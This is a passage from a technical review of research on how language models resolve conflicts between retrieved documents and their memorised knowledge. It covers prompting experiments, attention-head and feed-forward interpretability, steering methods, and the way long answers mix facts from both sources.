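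Both passages are in the input, so this is strictly a conflict between documents. It bears on memory because the written passage often contains what the model remembers. To test whether this explains the preference for the written passage, the researchers selected questions where the closed-book answer differed from both passages. GPT-3.5 gave its closed-book answer in only 0.9% of these cases, the written passage's answer in 67.8% and the Wikipedia passage's in 12.9%, although the Wikipedia passage was always correct. Agreement with memory therefore can't be the main reason for the preference.

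The model-written passages shared more words with the question than the retrieved ones did, and the preference for them was stronger where this difference was larger. They were also complete, while the retrieval system had cut Wikipedia into fixed-length pieces. When Tan and colleagues cut off the written passages too, the preference weakened. On a scale from −1 (always the retrieved passage) to 1 (always the written one), GPT-3.5 went from 0.75 to 0.48 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.64 to 0.57 on a set of trivia questions. A model that follows a document over its own closed-book answer may therefore favour its memory once it has written that memory out as a passage.

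### What the task asks for

Most conflict experiments assume that the model should answer from the document. *Task Matters* keeps the conflicting facts the same and changes the task. Sun and colleagues started with questions from existing datasets that had two answers, each with a supporting passage. They kept a question if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other under several wordings. They treated the accepted answer as the model's memory, whether or not it was true.

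The passage beside the question could agree with this answer, contradict it plausibly, or contradict it implausibly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, an implausible passage might blame a dance party of tiny aliens. There were five tasks:

| Task | What the model should do | Expected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge-free | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence in the passage |
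| Contextual | Answer from the passage alone | The passage's answer |
| Parametric | Ignore the passage | The memorised answer |
| Parametric-contextual | Combine one passage with its own knowledge | Both answers |
| RAG | Use two passages that disagree | Both answers |

Conflict between the passage and the model's memory hardly affected copying. In the contextual task, however, every model did worse when the two disagreed, even though the instructions excluded outside knowledge. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model's memory.

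The passage also interfered when the model was supposed to ignore it, especially when it contradicted the model plausibly. In the parametric task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradicting one, and 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one.

Jeripity Venkata got very different results with a similar instruction. In a separate test of 100 questions, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when they were told to use only the document. When they were told that the document might contain errors and asked for their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it in 6.1% of cases, Claude in 7.6%, Gemini in 11.8%, Llama in 50.6% and DeepSeek in 70.8%. No other change in that study had such a large effect.

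GPT-5.5 may be better than GPT-5.2 at following this kind of instruction, but the tests also differ. Jeripity Venkata used one false sentence with a randomly chosen name and warned the model about it. Sun and colleagues used whole passages supporting an answer that people had given, and did not warn the model. GPT-5.2 scored much better when the passages were implausible, which suggests that the quality of the rival answer explains a good part of the difference between the two models' results.

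When a task called for both answers, models rarely gave both. In the parametric-contextual task with a plausible passage, the five open models each chose exactly the two right options in at most 2.1% of cases. In the RAG task, where both answers were in the input, the best of them did so in 10.2%. The next table shows what the wrong replies contained, averaged over the models. In some versions the researchers repeated the contradicting passage several times, and in others they added an explanation of why its answer was right.

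| Task and contradicting passage | Only the memorised answer | Only the contradicting answer | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parametric-contextual, once | 26.1% | 32.0% | 41.9% |
| Parametric-contextual, repeated | 15.3% | 45.7% | 39.0% |
| Parametric-contextual, with explanation | 20.8% | 35.5% | 43.7% |
| RAG, once | 37.4% | 23.1% | 39.4% |
| RAG, repeated | 14.6% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| RAG, with explanation | 35.7% | 23.2% | 41.1% |

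In the RAG task, one-sided errors favoured the memorised answer until the other passage appeared several times. Repetition changed the errors far more than an explanation did, which matters for web search because several sites often copy the same text. The kind of question also matters. Augenstein reports that in a conflict, models often preferred the document when checking a claim but relied more on memory for common-sense questions.

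The two sources can also conflict in grading, where many researchers give a model the reference answer and ask it to mark other models' replies. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks with those of two people on 50 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the people agreed with each other at 0.90 and with GPT-4o at 0.79.

One disagreement was over whether a person can treat a toothache at home. The reference answer was yes. The reply agreed but also repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. The researchers conclude that the judge marked by its own beliefs instead of the reference. Fifty replies is a small sample, and in this example GPT-4o objected to the advice, not the "yes". Still, a judge that uses outside knowledge is a problem for conflict experiments,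 because they often need to count false replies as correct.

### Size and further training

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu and colleagues on a much larger scale. They gave models a false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the same fact. They tested 31 open models from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3), with up to 32 billion parameters, on capitals and five other kinds of fact.

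Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorised answers. Part of the reason is that small models knew fewer of the facts. When given no false sentence, the smallest Pythia model answered 13% of the questions correctly and the largest 53%. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters knew none of the book authors. But most of the models knew the capitals and official languages, and size still correlated with the share of memorised answers for these facts, at 0.48 and 0.43 respectively. Larger models therefore seem to rely on memory somewhat more even when smaller ones also know the fact.

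Post-training, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions or reasons at length, had a less consistent effect. On average, it lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3. The difference was even larger for book authors, where the share fell by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and rose by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 of the same size.

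Du, Kümpel and colleagues found that larger models followed the context less, which agrees with the finding above. They also found that instruction-following models followed it less than untuned ones. Fouilhé and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3, which was among the 18 models Du, Kümpel and colleagues tested. The difference may come from the set-up, because Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same raw text, without the chat format that instruction-following models normally receive, and allowed only ten tokens for the answer. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, but instruction-following and reasoning models are not normally used this way.

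The popularity effect also varied between models, appearing clearly in 17 of the 31 and not at all in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3's developers report training on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on so much data may learn even rare facts well, so popularity would no longer separate strong memories from weak ones. However, they estimated popularity from general word frequencies, which may not match those in Qwen3's private training data.

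### Whether a model has a stable tendency

In the same experiment, the wording of the question greatly changed how often the models answered from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence about a capital and asked for the answer in five ways, including an ordinary question and unfinished sentences such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital in 0.0% of cases with the ordinary question and 95.0% with the "Of course" wording. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 2.1% and 95.2%.

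The 95-point change for Qwen3-14B is the largest among the 31 models. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80 points, which seems to come from a separate test on the Pythia models alone. The GPT-2 models changed by only 7 to 16 points, so sensitivity to wording varies between models.

Irrelevant text also had large effects. Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of answers that followed the false sentence from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude from results like these that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model.

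Jeripity Venkata's results are similar. After giving its own answer, Gemini followed the false sentence more often than any of the other four models, but it rarely did so when told to use its own knowledge. DeepSeek followed it least often in the first case and most often in the second. A ranking of these models by how often they follow the false sentence would therefore depend on the prompt.

Even the effect of authority shrinks with small changes to the input. When Shih and colleagues asked about countries and states, high-authority wording raised the share of answers that followed the false claim by 45 and 49 percentage points. The effect fell to 12 and 7 points when they added redundant statements that identified each name with itself and told the model to output each possible answer unchanged. These additions did not alter the facts or the right answers.

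Some effects have the same direction across models. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens increased the share of answers that followed the context in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 points, so it is still hard to predict how often a particular model will follow a document.

The most extreme changes also come from artificial inputs, such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", which few people would ask a model to complete. With ordinary questions and real passages, the models that Kortukov and colleagues tested rarely kept a wrong memorised answer. A model may therefore behave more consistently within one application, where the instructions and document format stay the same, than across these experiments.

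## How the two sources compete inside the network

The experiments described so far changed the input and counted the answers. Researchers can also change one part of the network while it processes a document that contradicts the model's memorised answer, and see whether the output changes. This helps locate where in the network the two answers compete. Most of this work uses small open models and answers of one or two words, because information is much harder to trace through the network in longer texts.

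### The parts of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates the vectors in a series of layers. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers, and its larger version GPT-2 XL has 48. Each layer contains two kinds of parts:

- Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives each earlier position a weight and brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights.
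- Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time and help to recall stored facts. They can, for example, add information about Poland to the vector for the token "Poland".

Both kinds add their output to the vector that is already there, so the vector at each position is a running sum. If $x^{l}$ is the sum after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ the output of that layer's attention heads and $m^{l}$ the output of its feed-forward part, then

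$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. For two rival tokens, only the difference $\Delta$ between their scores matters:

$$\frac{p(\text{London})}{p(\text{Warsaw})} = e^{\Delta}.$$

If London's score is 2 higher than Warsaw's, London is about 7.4 times as likely. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head added to either score. They can also convert the partial sum after an earlier layer into scores, though these can be misleading in the first layers. These methods only suggest what a part of the model does, so researchers test it by removing or rescaling that part's output and running the model again.

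### One conflicting prompt, layer by layer

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how the open models GPT-2 XL and GPT-J process prompts that contradict a memorised fact, such as "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" They removed the outputs of a few neighbouring layers at a time, and separately stopped the final position from attending to particular words.

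In the early layers, the feed-forward parts add information to the vectors for words such as "Poland" and "London". Removing their output in these layers changed the probability of the answer a lot, while removing it in late layers changed it little or not at all. Attention heads then carry the question to the final position, first the relation ("capital of") and then the subject ("Poland"). From the middle layers on, heads at the final position bring in the two competing answers.

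"London" comes from that word in the first sentence. "Warsaw" comes largely from the word "Poland" in the same sentence, and less from "Poland" in the question. When GPT-2 XL was answering from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the memorised answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country name beside it made that answer less likely. The document therefore helps trigger recall of the memorised answer as well as supplying the false one.

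The network adds both answers to the running sum at the final position, mostly in its second half. In GPT-2 XL, attention heads brought in the answer mainly between layers 24 and 48. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two answers' scores separated decisively only in the second half of the network in each model family they tested.

Attention heads can do part of the recall as well as copying, so recall is not confined to the feed-forward layers. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two heads that carry a country's name to the final position, one of which also maps countries to their capitals.

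Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL two sentences, one naming a country's true capital and the other a false one. The model answered with the capital that matched its memory 97.6% of the time, but it now copied the capital from the text instead of recalling it from the country's name.

### How a model trained for retrieval decides whether to copy

GPT-2 XL was not trained to use retrieved passages, unlike ATLAS, which was trained together with a search component. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) asked ATLAS for the capital of Sweden and varied the passage they gave it.

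| Claim in the passage | Answer | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Milan is Sweden's capital | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan is well known in Sweden | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan is the capital (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Milan is well known (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| Milan is Italy's capital | Stockholm | 0.64 |

ATLAS copied "Milan" most confidently from the second passage, even though that passage doesn't state that Milan is a capital. In this example, the model seems to have matched the word "Sweden" and taken the nearest city name, using little of the sentence's meaning.

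To find out which words mattered in general, Farahani and Johansson added noise to the vectors for the subject or the relation in the passage. They then restored one internal state at a time and measured how far the answer moved back towards the passage. In the early layers, the states for the subject and relation had the most effect, in about equal measure. In later layers, the state for the word that the model would copy had the most effect. They conclude that ATLAS first checks whether a passage is relevant and then copies from it.

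In ATLAS, the feed-forward parts affected copying more than attention did, unlike in GPT-2 XL. ATLAS processes the passage with one network and generates the answer with another, and the researchers suggest that the feed-forward parts translate between the two. They caution that ATLAS was trained on passages of varying quality, so an ordinary chatbot with a search tool may not perform the same relevance check.

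### Rescaling one head

If particular heads supply the competing answers, changing those heads should change which answer the model gives. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this on capitals with Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads. They used 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the false sentence. They calculated how much each head added to the memorised city's score and to the false city's score, then tried rescaling the heads with the largest difference between the two.

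The most effective change was to multiply the output of one head in layer 15 by −0.7, which reverses its contribution. Across all 62,992 combinations of a country and a false capital, the share of replies giving the false capital rose from 26% to 86%, while the share giving the memorised one fell from 43% to 4%. Replies with neither city also fell, from about 31% to 10%, and account for part of the increase.

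Making the model answer from memory was much harder. Amplifying the same head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because the feed-forward parts also store facts.

The head also seems to supply knowledge about places rather than favour memory in general, since the tokens it promoted most strongly were largely geographical. On COUNTERFACT, a set of facts about many subjects, the same change made both the document's answer and the memorised one less common, and invalid replies more common.

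### When recall wins by suppressing the copy

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Competition of Mechanisms* that the main attention heads that favour memory in GPT-2 small lower the score of the document's answer rather than raise the score of the memorised one. Each prompt gave a false statement, then repeated it without its last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false answer in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

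The false answer gained its lead after the fifth layer, and attention contributed more to that lead than the feed-forward layers did. Two attention heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of the total effect against the false answer. Like the copying heads, both attended to the word "Google", but they lowered its score.

The researchers then made each of these two heads give that word five times as much weight. This changed two of the model's 33,264 attention weights and raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three weights raised it from 30% to 50%.

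Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They first corrected the data, which were meant to include only facts the model had memorised. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small gave the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. With the corrected data, they confirmed the main results on both models, including the suppression.

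They did not confirm Ortu and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 recalls the memorised answer at the subject ("iPhone") in its early layers. Many prompts in the original study were about products whose names begin with the manufacturer, such as "Honda Aviator", so the subject already contained the answer. For other topics, the memorised answer had no strong score at the subject. This weakens the evidence from reading scores, but not the evidence from Jin and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL, which blocked attention and used countries whose names rarely reveal the capital.

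The two-head change also worked less well elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, it made true answers the majority in only three subject areas, two of them cars and computers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the researchers found little specialisation among heads. Switching off the one head that strongly favoured the false answer, or amplifying the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They could not tell whether more heads are involved in Llama or whether their method missed the important ones.

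Rewording the prompt worked about as well as changing the heads. When the second half became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 49.8% of cases, compared with 5.0% for the repeated sentence. The model had therefore probably favoured the false answer largely because it tended to complete a repeated sentence. Retrieved documents seldom contain the user's question almost word for word.

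Combining the question format with the head change left only 175 false answers out of 4,329, but about a third of the replies were neither true nor false. This is consistent with the heads suppressing the copied answer without supplying the correct one.

### Removing heads that favour one source

Jin and colleagues removed whole groups of heads. To choose the heads, they ran a prompt normally and again with the false capital replaced by a placeholder. They then repeated the normal run with one head's output taken from the placeholder run. If this reduced the lead of the document's answer over the memorised one, they called the head a context head, because it had been supporting the document's answer. They identified memory heads with a similar test.

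For questions about capitals, removing context heads raised the average share of memorised answers across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of document answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads could therefore shift answers towards either source, which rescaling one head had not done.

The heads came from the capitals test alone, and their effect on other facts varied. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorised answers rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. A written instruction to answer from memory reduced the share of memorised answers for capitals from 59.2% to 12.5%, probably because GPT-2 XL was not trained to follow instructions.

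On real questions with retrieved passages, the method also made the models' answers contain the right information about 6% more often on average. The removed heads may have had other uses, but Jin and colleagues did not test whether the models got worse at other tasks.

### Heads whose effect reverses

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head can favour memory with one document and the context with another, although the names "memory head" and "context head" suggest fixed roles. Using Gemma-2b, a small Google model, they compared the effect of a single false sentence with that of a fluent passage supporting the same false answer.

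They took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single sentence. With the fluent passage, removing two of these four had the opposite effect. Removing one head in layer 9, for instance, raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 in the first case and lowered it by 0.17 in the second. (The paper calls these "context heads", although under Jin and colleagues' definition a head that holds back the document's answer would be a memory head.)

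Changes that work separately can also interfere with each other. With the fluent passage, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most useful head raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each head works on a sum that earlier heads have altered, so removing an early head can change what a later one does.

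Li and colleagues show how this could arise in a simplified two-layer network that learns two tasks, recalling a fact about a subject and copying a word that followed an earlier trigger word. One attention head in the second layer can do both. When an input calls for both at once, the network recalls the fact if

$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

and otherwise copies the word. $C_1$ and $C_2$ measure how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject. $C_3$ and $C_4$ measure how strongly it turns each of these into an answer. If $C_3$ and $C_4$ are equal, the head follows whichever it attends to more. The network has no separate component for choosing a source. It only has two learned habits that sometimes apply to the same input, and Li and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce such a head, under simplifying assumptions.

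The toy network also shows why removing several heads can fail. Once the first head is gone, the second can no longer copy and starts to recall the fact. Removing the second head too, because it initially looked like a copying head, therefore removes the recall.

The steering method JuICE tries to avoid this by using only heads that help with every kind of conflict tested, chosen using as few as four examples. It runs the model once unchanged and saves those heads' outputs, then runs it again with rescaled copies of the saved outputs added. The table gives the average percentage of correct memorised answers across six kinds of fact.

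| Model and false document | No change | Removing heads (Jin and colleagues) | Rescaling in one run | JuICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2b, one sentence | 11.3 | 41.1 | 59.4 | 75.3 |
| Gemma-2b, fluent passage | 0.2 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, one sentence | 25.9 | 82.0 | 74.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, fluent passage | 0.2 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |

With no false document, Gemma-2b answered 78.1% of questions correctly and Llama 2 7B 82.5%, so JuICE recovered almost all of their correct memorised answers. It was less successful at making models follow a document. On passages with a swapped name, it raised the share of answers that matched the document from 24.5% to 49.5% for Llama 2 7B, and from 18.5% to 35.3% for Llama 3 8B.

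### Both answers are available when the model states one

After a false passage reduced correct answers to 0.2%, JuICE brought most of them back without adding any facts, so the model must still have been able to recall those answers.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, steered a model towards either the document or its memory on the same conflicting prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's running sum into many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features active when the model followed the document with those active when it relied on memory. To steer the model, they subtracted features linked to the unwanted source and added features linked to the other.

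On questions with swapped names, Llama 3 8B gave the memorised answer 26.6% of the time and the document's answer 42.7% of the time. Steering the model towards each answer in turn raised these rates to 47.5% and 77.7%. The steered rates add up to about 125%, but they could not exceed 100% if each question could produce only one of the answers. At least a quarter of the questions must therefore have produced either answer, depending on the steering. The same calculation gives at least 18% for Gemma-2-9B and 13% for Llama 2 7B.

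The edits came from averages over other prompts, so the answers had to come from the model's memory and the passage. Later layers could have retrieved one of the answers after the edit, so it is safer to say that both were available to the model than that it had already worked them out by the edited layers. Trained classifiers could also detect the conflict in the middle layers, where steering worked best.

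*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) suggests that, in many models, a single direction in the model's vectors may control the choice between context and memory. Many attention heads can still contribute to that choice, since their outputs are all added to the same sum.

Later work still found effects in several layers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, tested questions where models had ignored the document. In Gemma-2-9B, steering with some single features worked better than steering with all the features the earlier method had selected in the same layer. Their own method used only eight features across several layers, which worked better together than any one of them did alone. Much of the earlier edit was probably noise, but the choice of source doesn't seem to happen at one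 point in the network.

### Why the outcome can change from token to token

The model runs again for every token, so the heads at each new position can attend to different words, and the score difference $\Delta$ takes a new value. A model that follows the document at the first token may therefore follow its memorised knowledge at a later one.

In the bookseller's case, an answer that has reached "The fair opens on" can continue with "20", copied from the notice, or "14", recalled from training. When it reaches the stall deadline, it can continue with "17", recalled for 17 May, or "23", which the model would have to work out for 23 August. Here are some invented probabilities:

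| Point in the answer | Outdated memory | Consistent with the notice | Anything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening date | 14: 0.10 | 20: 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Deadline, after "20 September" | 17: 0.60 | 23: 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Deadline, after "14 June" | 17: 0.95 | 23: 0.01 | 0.04 |

If the rest of each date follows from its first number, the mixed answer (20 September and 17 May) has a probability of $0.85 \times 0.60 = 0.51$. The correct answer has a probability of about 0.21, and the fully outdated one about 0.10. A model that always picks the most probable token would give the mixed answer.

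An answer can also mix the two sources when the document states every fact the answer needs. Suppose a document corrects ten memorised facts, and an answer repeats each correction with probability 0.95. If these outcomes were independent, the chance of repeating all ten would be $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so about 40% of answers would take at least one fact from somewhere other than the document.

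In practice, the outcomes depend on one another, because later heads can attend to the tokens already written and to the vectors at earlier positions. Writing "September" may make an August deadline more likely, which would reduce mixing, but it may have little effect if the model has strongly memorised the old deadline.

The steering results suggest that a choice between the document and memory usually lasts at least to the end of a name. Zhao and colleagues edited only the last position of the input, before the first answer token, but counted a reply as correct only if the whole answer matched. The edit must therefore usually have affected the rest of the name too, either through the first token or directly from the edited position.

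These experiments don't show whether the choice also lasts until the next fact. Ortu and colleagues used only one-token answers, the other attention-head experiments scored short answers to single questions, and Zhao and colleagues list longer answers as untested. These models run the computation again for every token they generate, but the claim that a model alternates between the two sources within a long answer, and any estimate of how often, is an inference from short answers.

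## How one answer comes to mix the two sources

A model runs a new computation for each token, so an answer of several sentences gives it many chances to draw on either the document or memory. Studies of longer answers, chains of reasoning and computer programs suggest three ways one answer can come to contain claims from both sources.

| Route | From the document | From memory | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
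| Filling a gap | The fair opens on 20 September. | Stall applications closed on 17 May. | The bookseller gives up nearly twelve weeks early. |
| Reasoning in steps | Keir Starmer is the British prime minister. | The prime minister's wife is Akshata Murty. | The answer gives the birthplace of the previous prime minister's wife. |
| Writing code | The function `concat` joins two tables. | The older function `append` does too. | The program uses both and stops with an error at the second. |

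### Filling gaps from memory

In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) measured how much models add to a document when they write freely about a topic. To build their dataset, WikiAtomic, they had GPT-4o break each of 200 Wikipedia articles into 50 single-fact statements. They then gave nine models between 2 and 50 of the statements and asked them to use this information to tell the user about the topic.

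The researchers also split the answers into single claims and ran an entailment check on each one. They counted a claim as coming from the context if it followed from the supplied statements, and otherwise as coming from memory. For example, GPT-4o received four statements about the Boeing 717 airliner. It repeated that the plane has two engines and added that it can carry up to 117 passengers, which was in none of the four statements.

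The table gives the percentage of claims that did not follow from the context, for five of the models and for all nine together.

| Model | 10 statements | 30 statements | 50 statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 31 | 33 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 34 | 31 |
| Phi-3 | 76 | 58 | 51 |
| All nine models | 44 | 33 | 33 |

Tao and colleagues summarise the mix as about 70% context and 30% memory, which fits the results for longer inputs if we leave out Phi-3, the smallest model. The memory share never reached zero. The models added claims of their own even while leaving out some of the supplied statements, so they weren't simply running out of material.

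These figures are for models from 2024, and they don't cover cases where document and memory disagree. The researchers chose Wikipedia articles because the models had probably seen them in training, so the two sources agreed. This overlap also makes the split a better measure of whether the document supports a claim than of where the model got it, because the check credits the document with any remembered claim that also appears there. A claim that failed the check could be remembered, invented, or a garbled copy of a statement in the document. The true share of remembered claims could therefore be higher or lower than 30%.

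One small test suggests that many of the added claims came from memory. When the topic was the university protests of April 2024, about which most of the models had no memorised knowledge, answers based on 50 statements added little to those statements. The added claims also almost disappeared when the researchers asked for an answer "using the provided context only", which they did on 20 of the topics.

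An obvious way to check whether an added claim is remembered is to ask for the same fact in a separate closed-book question. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, show how unreliable this can be. They gave 16 open models 600 long questions that each asked for five facts, and also asked for every fact on its own, without any documents. For roughly a quarter of the facts, a model was right in one format and wrong in the other, usually right in the short one. Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. (Later facts may also have been harder, so position may not explain the whole drop.)

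Newer models show little sign of filling gaps in a text from memory when they answer one question at a time. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions and made fictitious versions of each text by replacing the names, dates and numbers. Some questions asked for information missing from the text, and the correct response was to decline. A model could fill the gap from memory only when the text was real, so a model that often fills gaps should decline more readily when the text is fictitious.

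Across nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference on questions that required reasoning ranged from 5.5 percentage points in one direction to 4.2 in the other, and most of the differences were too small to be reliable. This is only weak evidence against gap-filling in general, because in an open-ended answer the model also selects what else to mention.

### A remembered fact that no longer fits

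Memory can also enter between two steps of reasoning. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, use the example of a question about where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. Suppose the model's training ended while Rishi Sunak held the office, and the document supplies one newer fact, that the prime minister is Keir Starmer. A correct answer takes three steps:

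1. The prime minister is Keir Starmer (from the document).
2. Starmer's wife is Victoria Starmer (from memory).
3. Victoria Starmer was born in England (from memory).

The model goes wrong if it bases the second step on what it memorised about "the prime minister's wife" instead of what it memorised about Starmer. In its training data, that phrase referred to Akshata Murty, who was born in India. The answer then reads: "The prime minister is Keir Starmer, and his wife was born in India." The memorised information about Murty is still true except for her link to the office, which is out of date, and the document never mentioned her.

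A model that ignored the document and reasoned from Sunak would also answer India. Researchers therefore can't tell from the final answer alone whether the model mixed its sources, and have to examine the steps that led to it.

Feng and colleagues built a test called TRACK to do this. It has 1,500 problems, divided equally between three kinds:

- questions that link two to six facts from Wikidata, as it stood in September 2025;
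- programming tasks that need particular functions from existing libraries;
- mathematics problems with worked solutions.

The researchers split each problem into the facts it requires, about four or five on average. For the mathematics problems, a "fact" is a step in the solution, such as the length of one side of a triangle. They asked the model for each fact ten times without a document, and counted it as known if the most frequent answer was correct. Then they gave the model the whole problem twice, once alone and once with the facts it had not known. They instructed the model to update its knowledge if that knowledge conflicted with the supplied facts.

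Each reply received three scores. Answer Pass records whether the final answer is correct. Full Knowledge Entailment records whether every required fact follows from the written reasoning, or from the program in a coding task. Holistic Pass requires both. In the prime minister example, a model could name the wrong wife in its reasoning and still get an Answer Pass if both women came from the same country, but it would fail the other two.

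The next table gives percentages without and then with the missing facts, when the researchers simply added these to the question.

| Model | Linked facts: correct answer | Linked facts: Holistic Pass | Code: Holistic Pass | Mathematics: Holistic Pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.1 → 7.6 | 0.9 → 1.1 | 5.7 → 4.1 | 20.0 → 22.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.1 → 23.3 | 5.3 → 7.3 | 15.3 → 16.8 | 40.5 → 40.4 |
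| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6 → 34.0 | 12.5 → 13.1 | 18.7 → 18.1 | 34.8 → 33.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1 → 90.9 | 4.5 → 83.6 | 17.4 → 18.3 | 48.3 → 49.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.2 → 94.1 | 7.7 → 80.5 | 24.7 → 28.2 | 63.0 → 62.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.8 → 91.6 | 10.3 → 77.7 | 27.2 → 27.8 | 68.8 → 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8 → 93.7 | 22.9 → 70.8 | 35.9 → 36.8 | 79.3 → 86.4 |

OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, reached 79.6%, 40.6% and 87.2% Holistic Pass on the three kinds of problem when it had the facts.

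On linked facts, the Qwen and GPT models used the document very well, but it made little difference to the Llama models. This is odd, because Kortukov and colleagues found that an older and smaller Llama model rarely kept a wrong answer when a document corrected it. Even when the researchers later supplied the facts for all 500 questions at once, the largest Llama model scored about the same as it did with none. It seems to have ignored the supplied facts, and the format of the prompt may be part of the reason.

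The abstract's main claim is that supplying correct facts can make models worse. The table gives little support for this, because its few decreases are within the margins of error. The clearer decreases came from more elaborate methods. For example, MeLLo, which splits the problem into smaller questions and looks up a fact for each, reduced Llama 3.2 11B's Holistic Pass from 34.8% to 20.3% in mathematics and from 18.7% to 9.4% in code.

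With the facts and more time to reason, Qwen3 1.7B's share of correct answers in mathematics rose from 58.6% to 75.6%, but its Holistic Pass fell from 48.3% to 7.1% because its written reasoning no longer contained all the expected steps. In code, Qwen3 8B's share of correct programs fell from 39.7% to 32.1% with longer reasoning.

Supplying more facts also reduced some scores. On linked facts, Qwen3 1.7B's Holistic Pass fell from 83.6% with only the facts it was missing for the question being asked to 59.3% with the facts for 10 questions, 46.7% with those for 100 and 22.2% with those for all 500. GPT-4.1-mini stayed close to 71% throughout. The added facts belonged to other questions, so they added no conflicts to the one being asked. The drop shows that small models had trouble finding the relevant fact in a long list, which is a different problem from giving up a remembered one.

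### Where the chains broke

Feng and colleagues traced the failures fact by fact. On average across the models, 7.9% to 14.6% of required facts, depending on the kind of problem, were the first in their chain that the reasoning omitted or contradicted. Another 7.6% to 32.2% failed after an earlier fact in the same chain had failed. The researchers attribute these later failures to the first one, but some might have happened anyway. The first fact to fail was sometimes one the model had known in the closed-book test and sometimes one it had been supplied.

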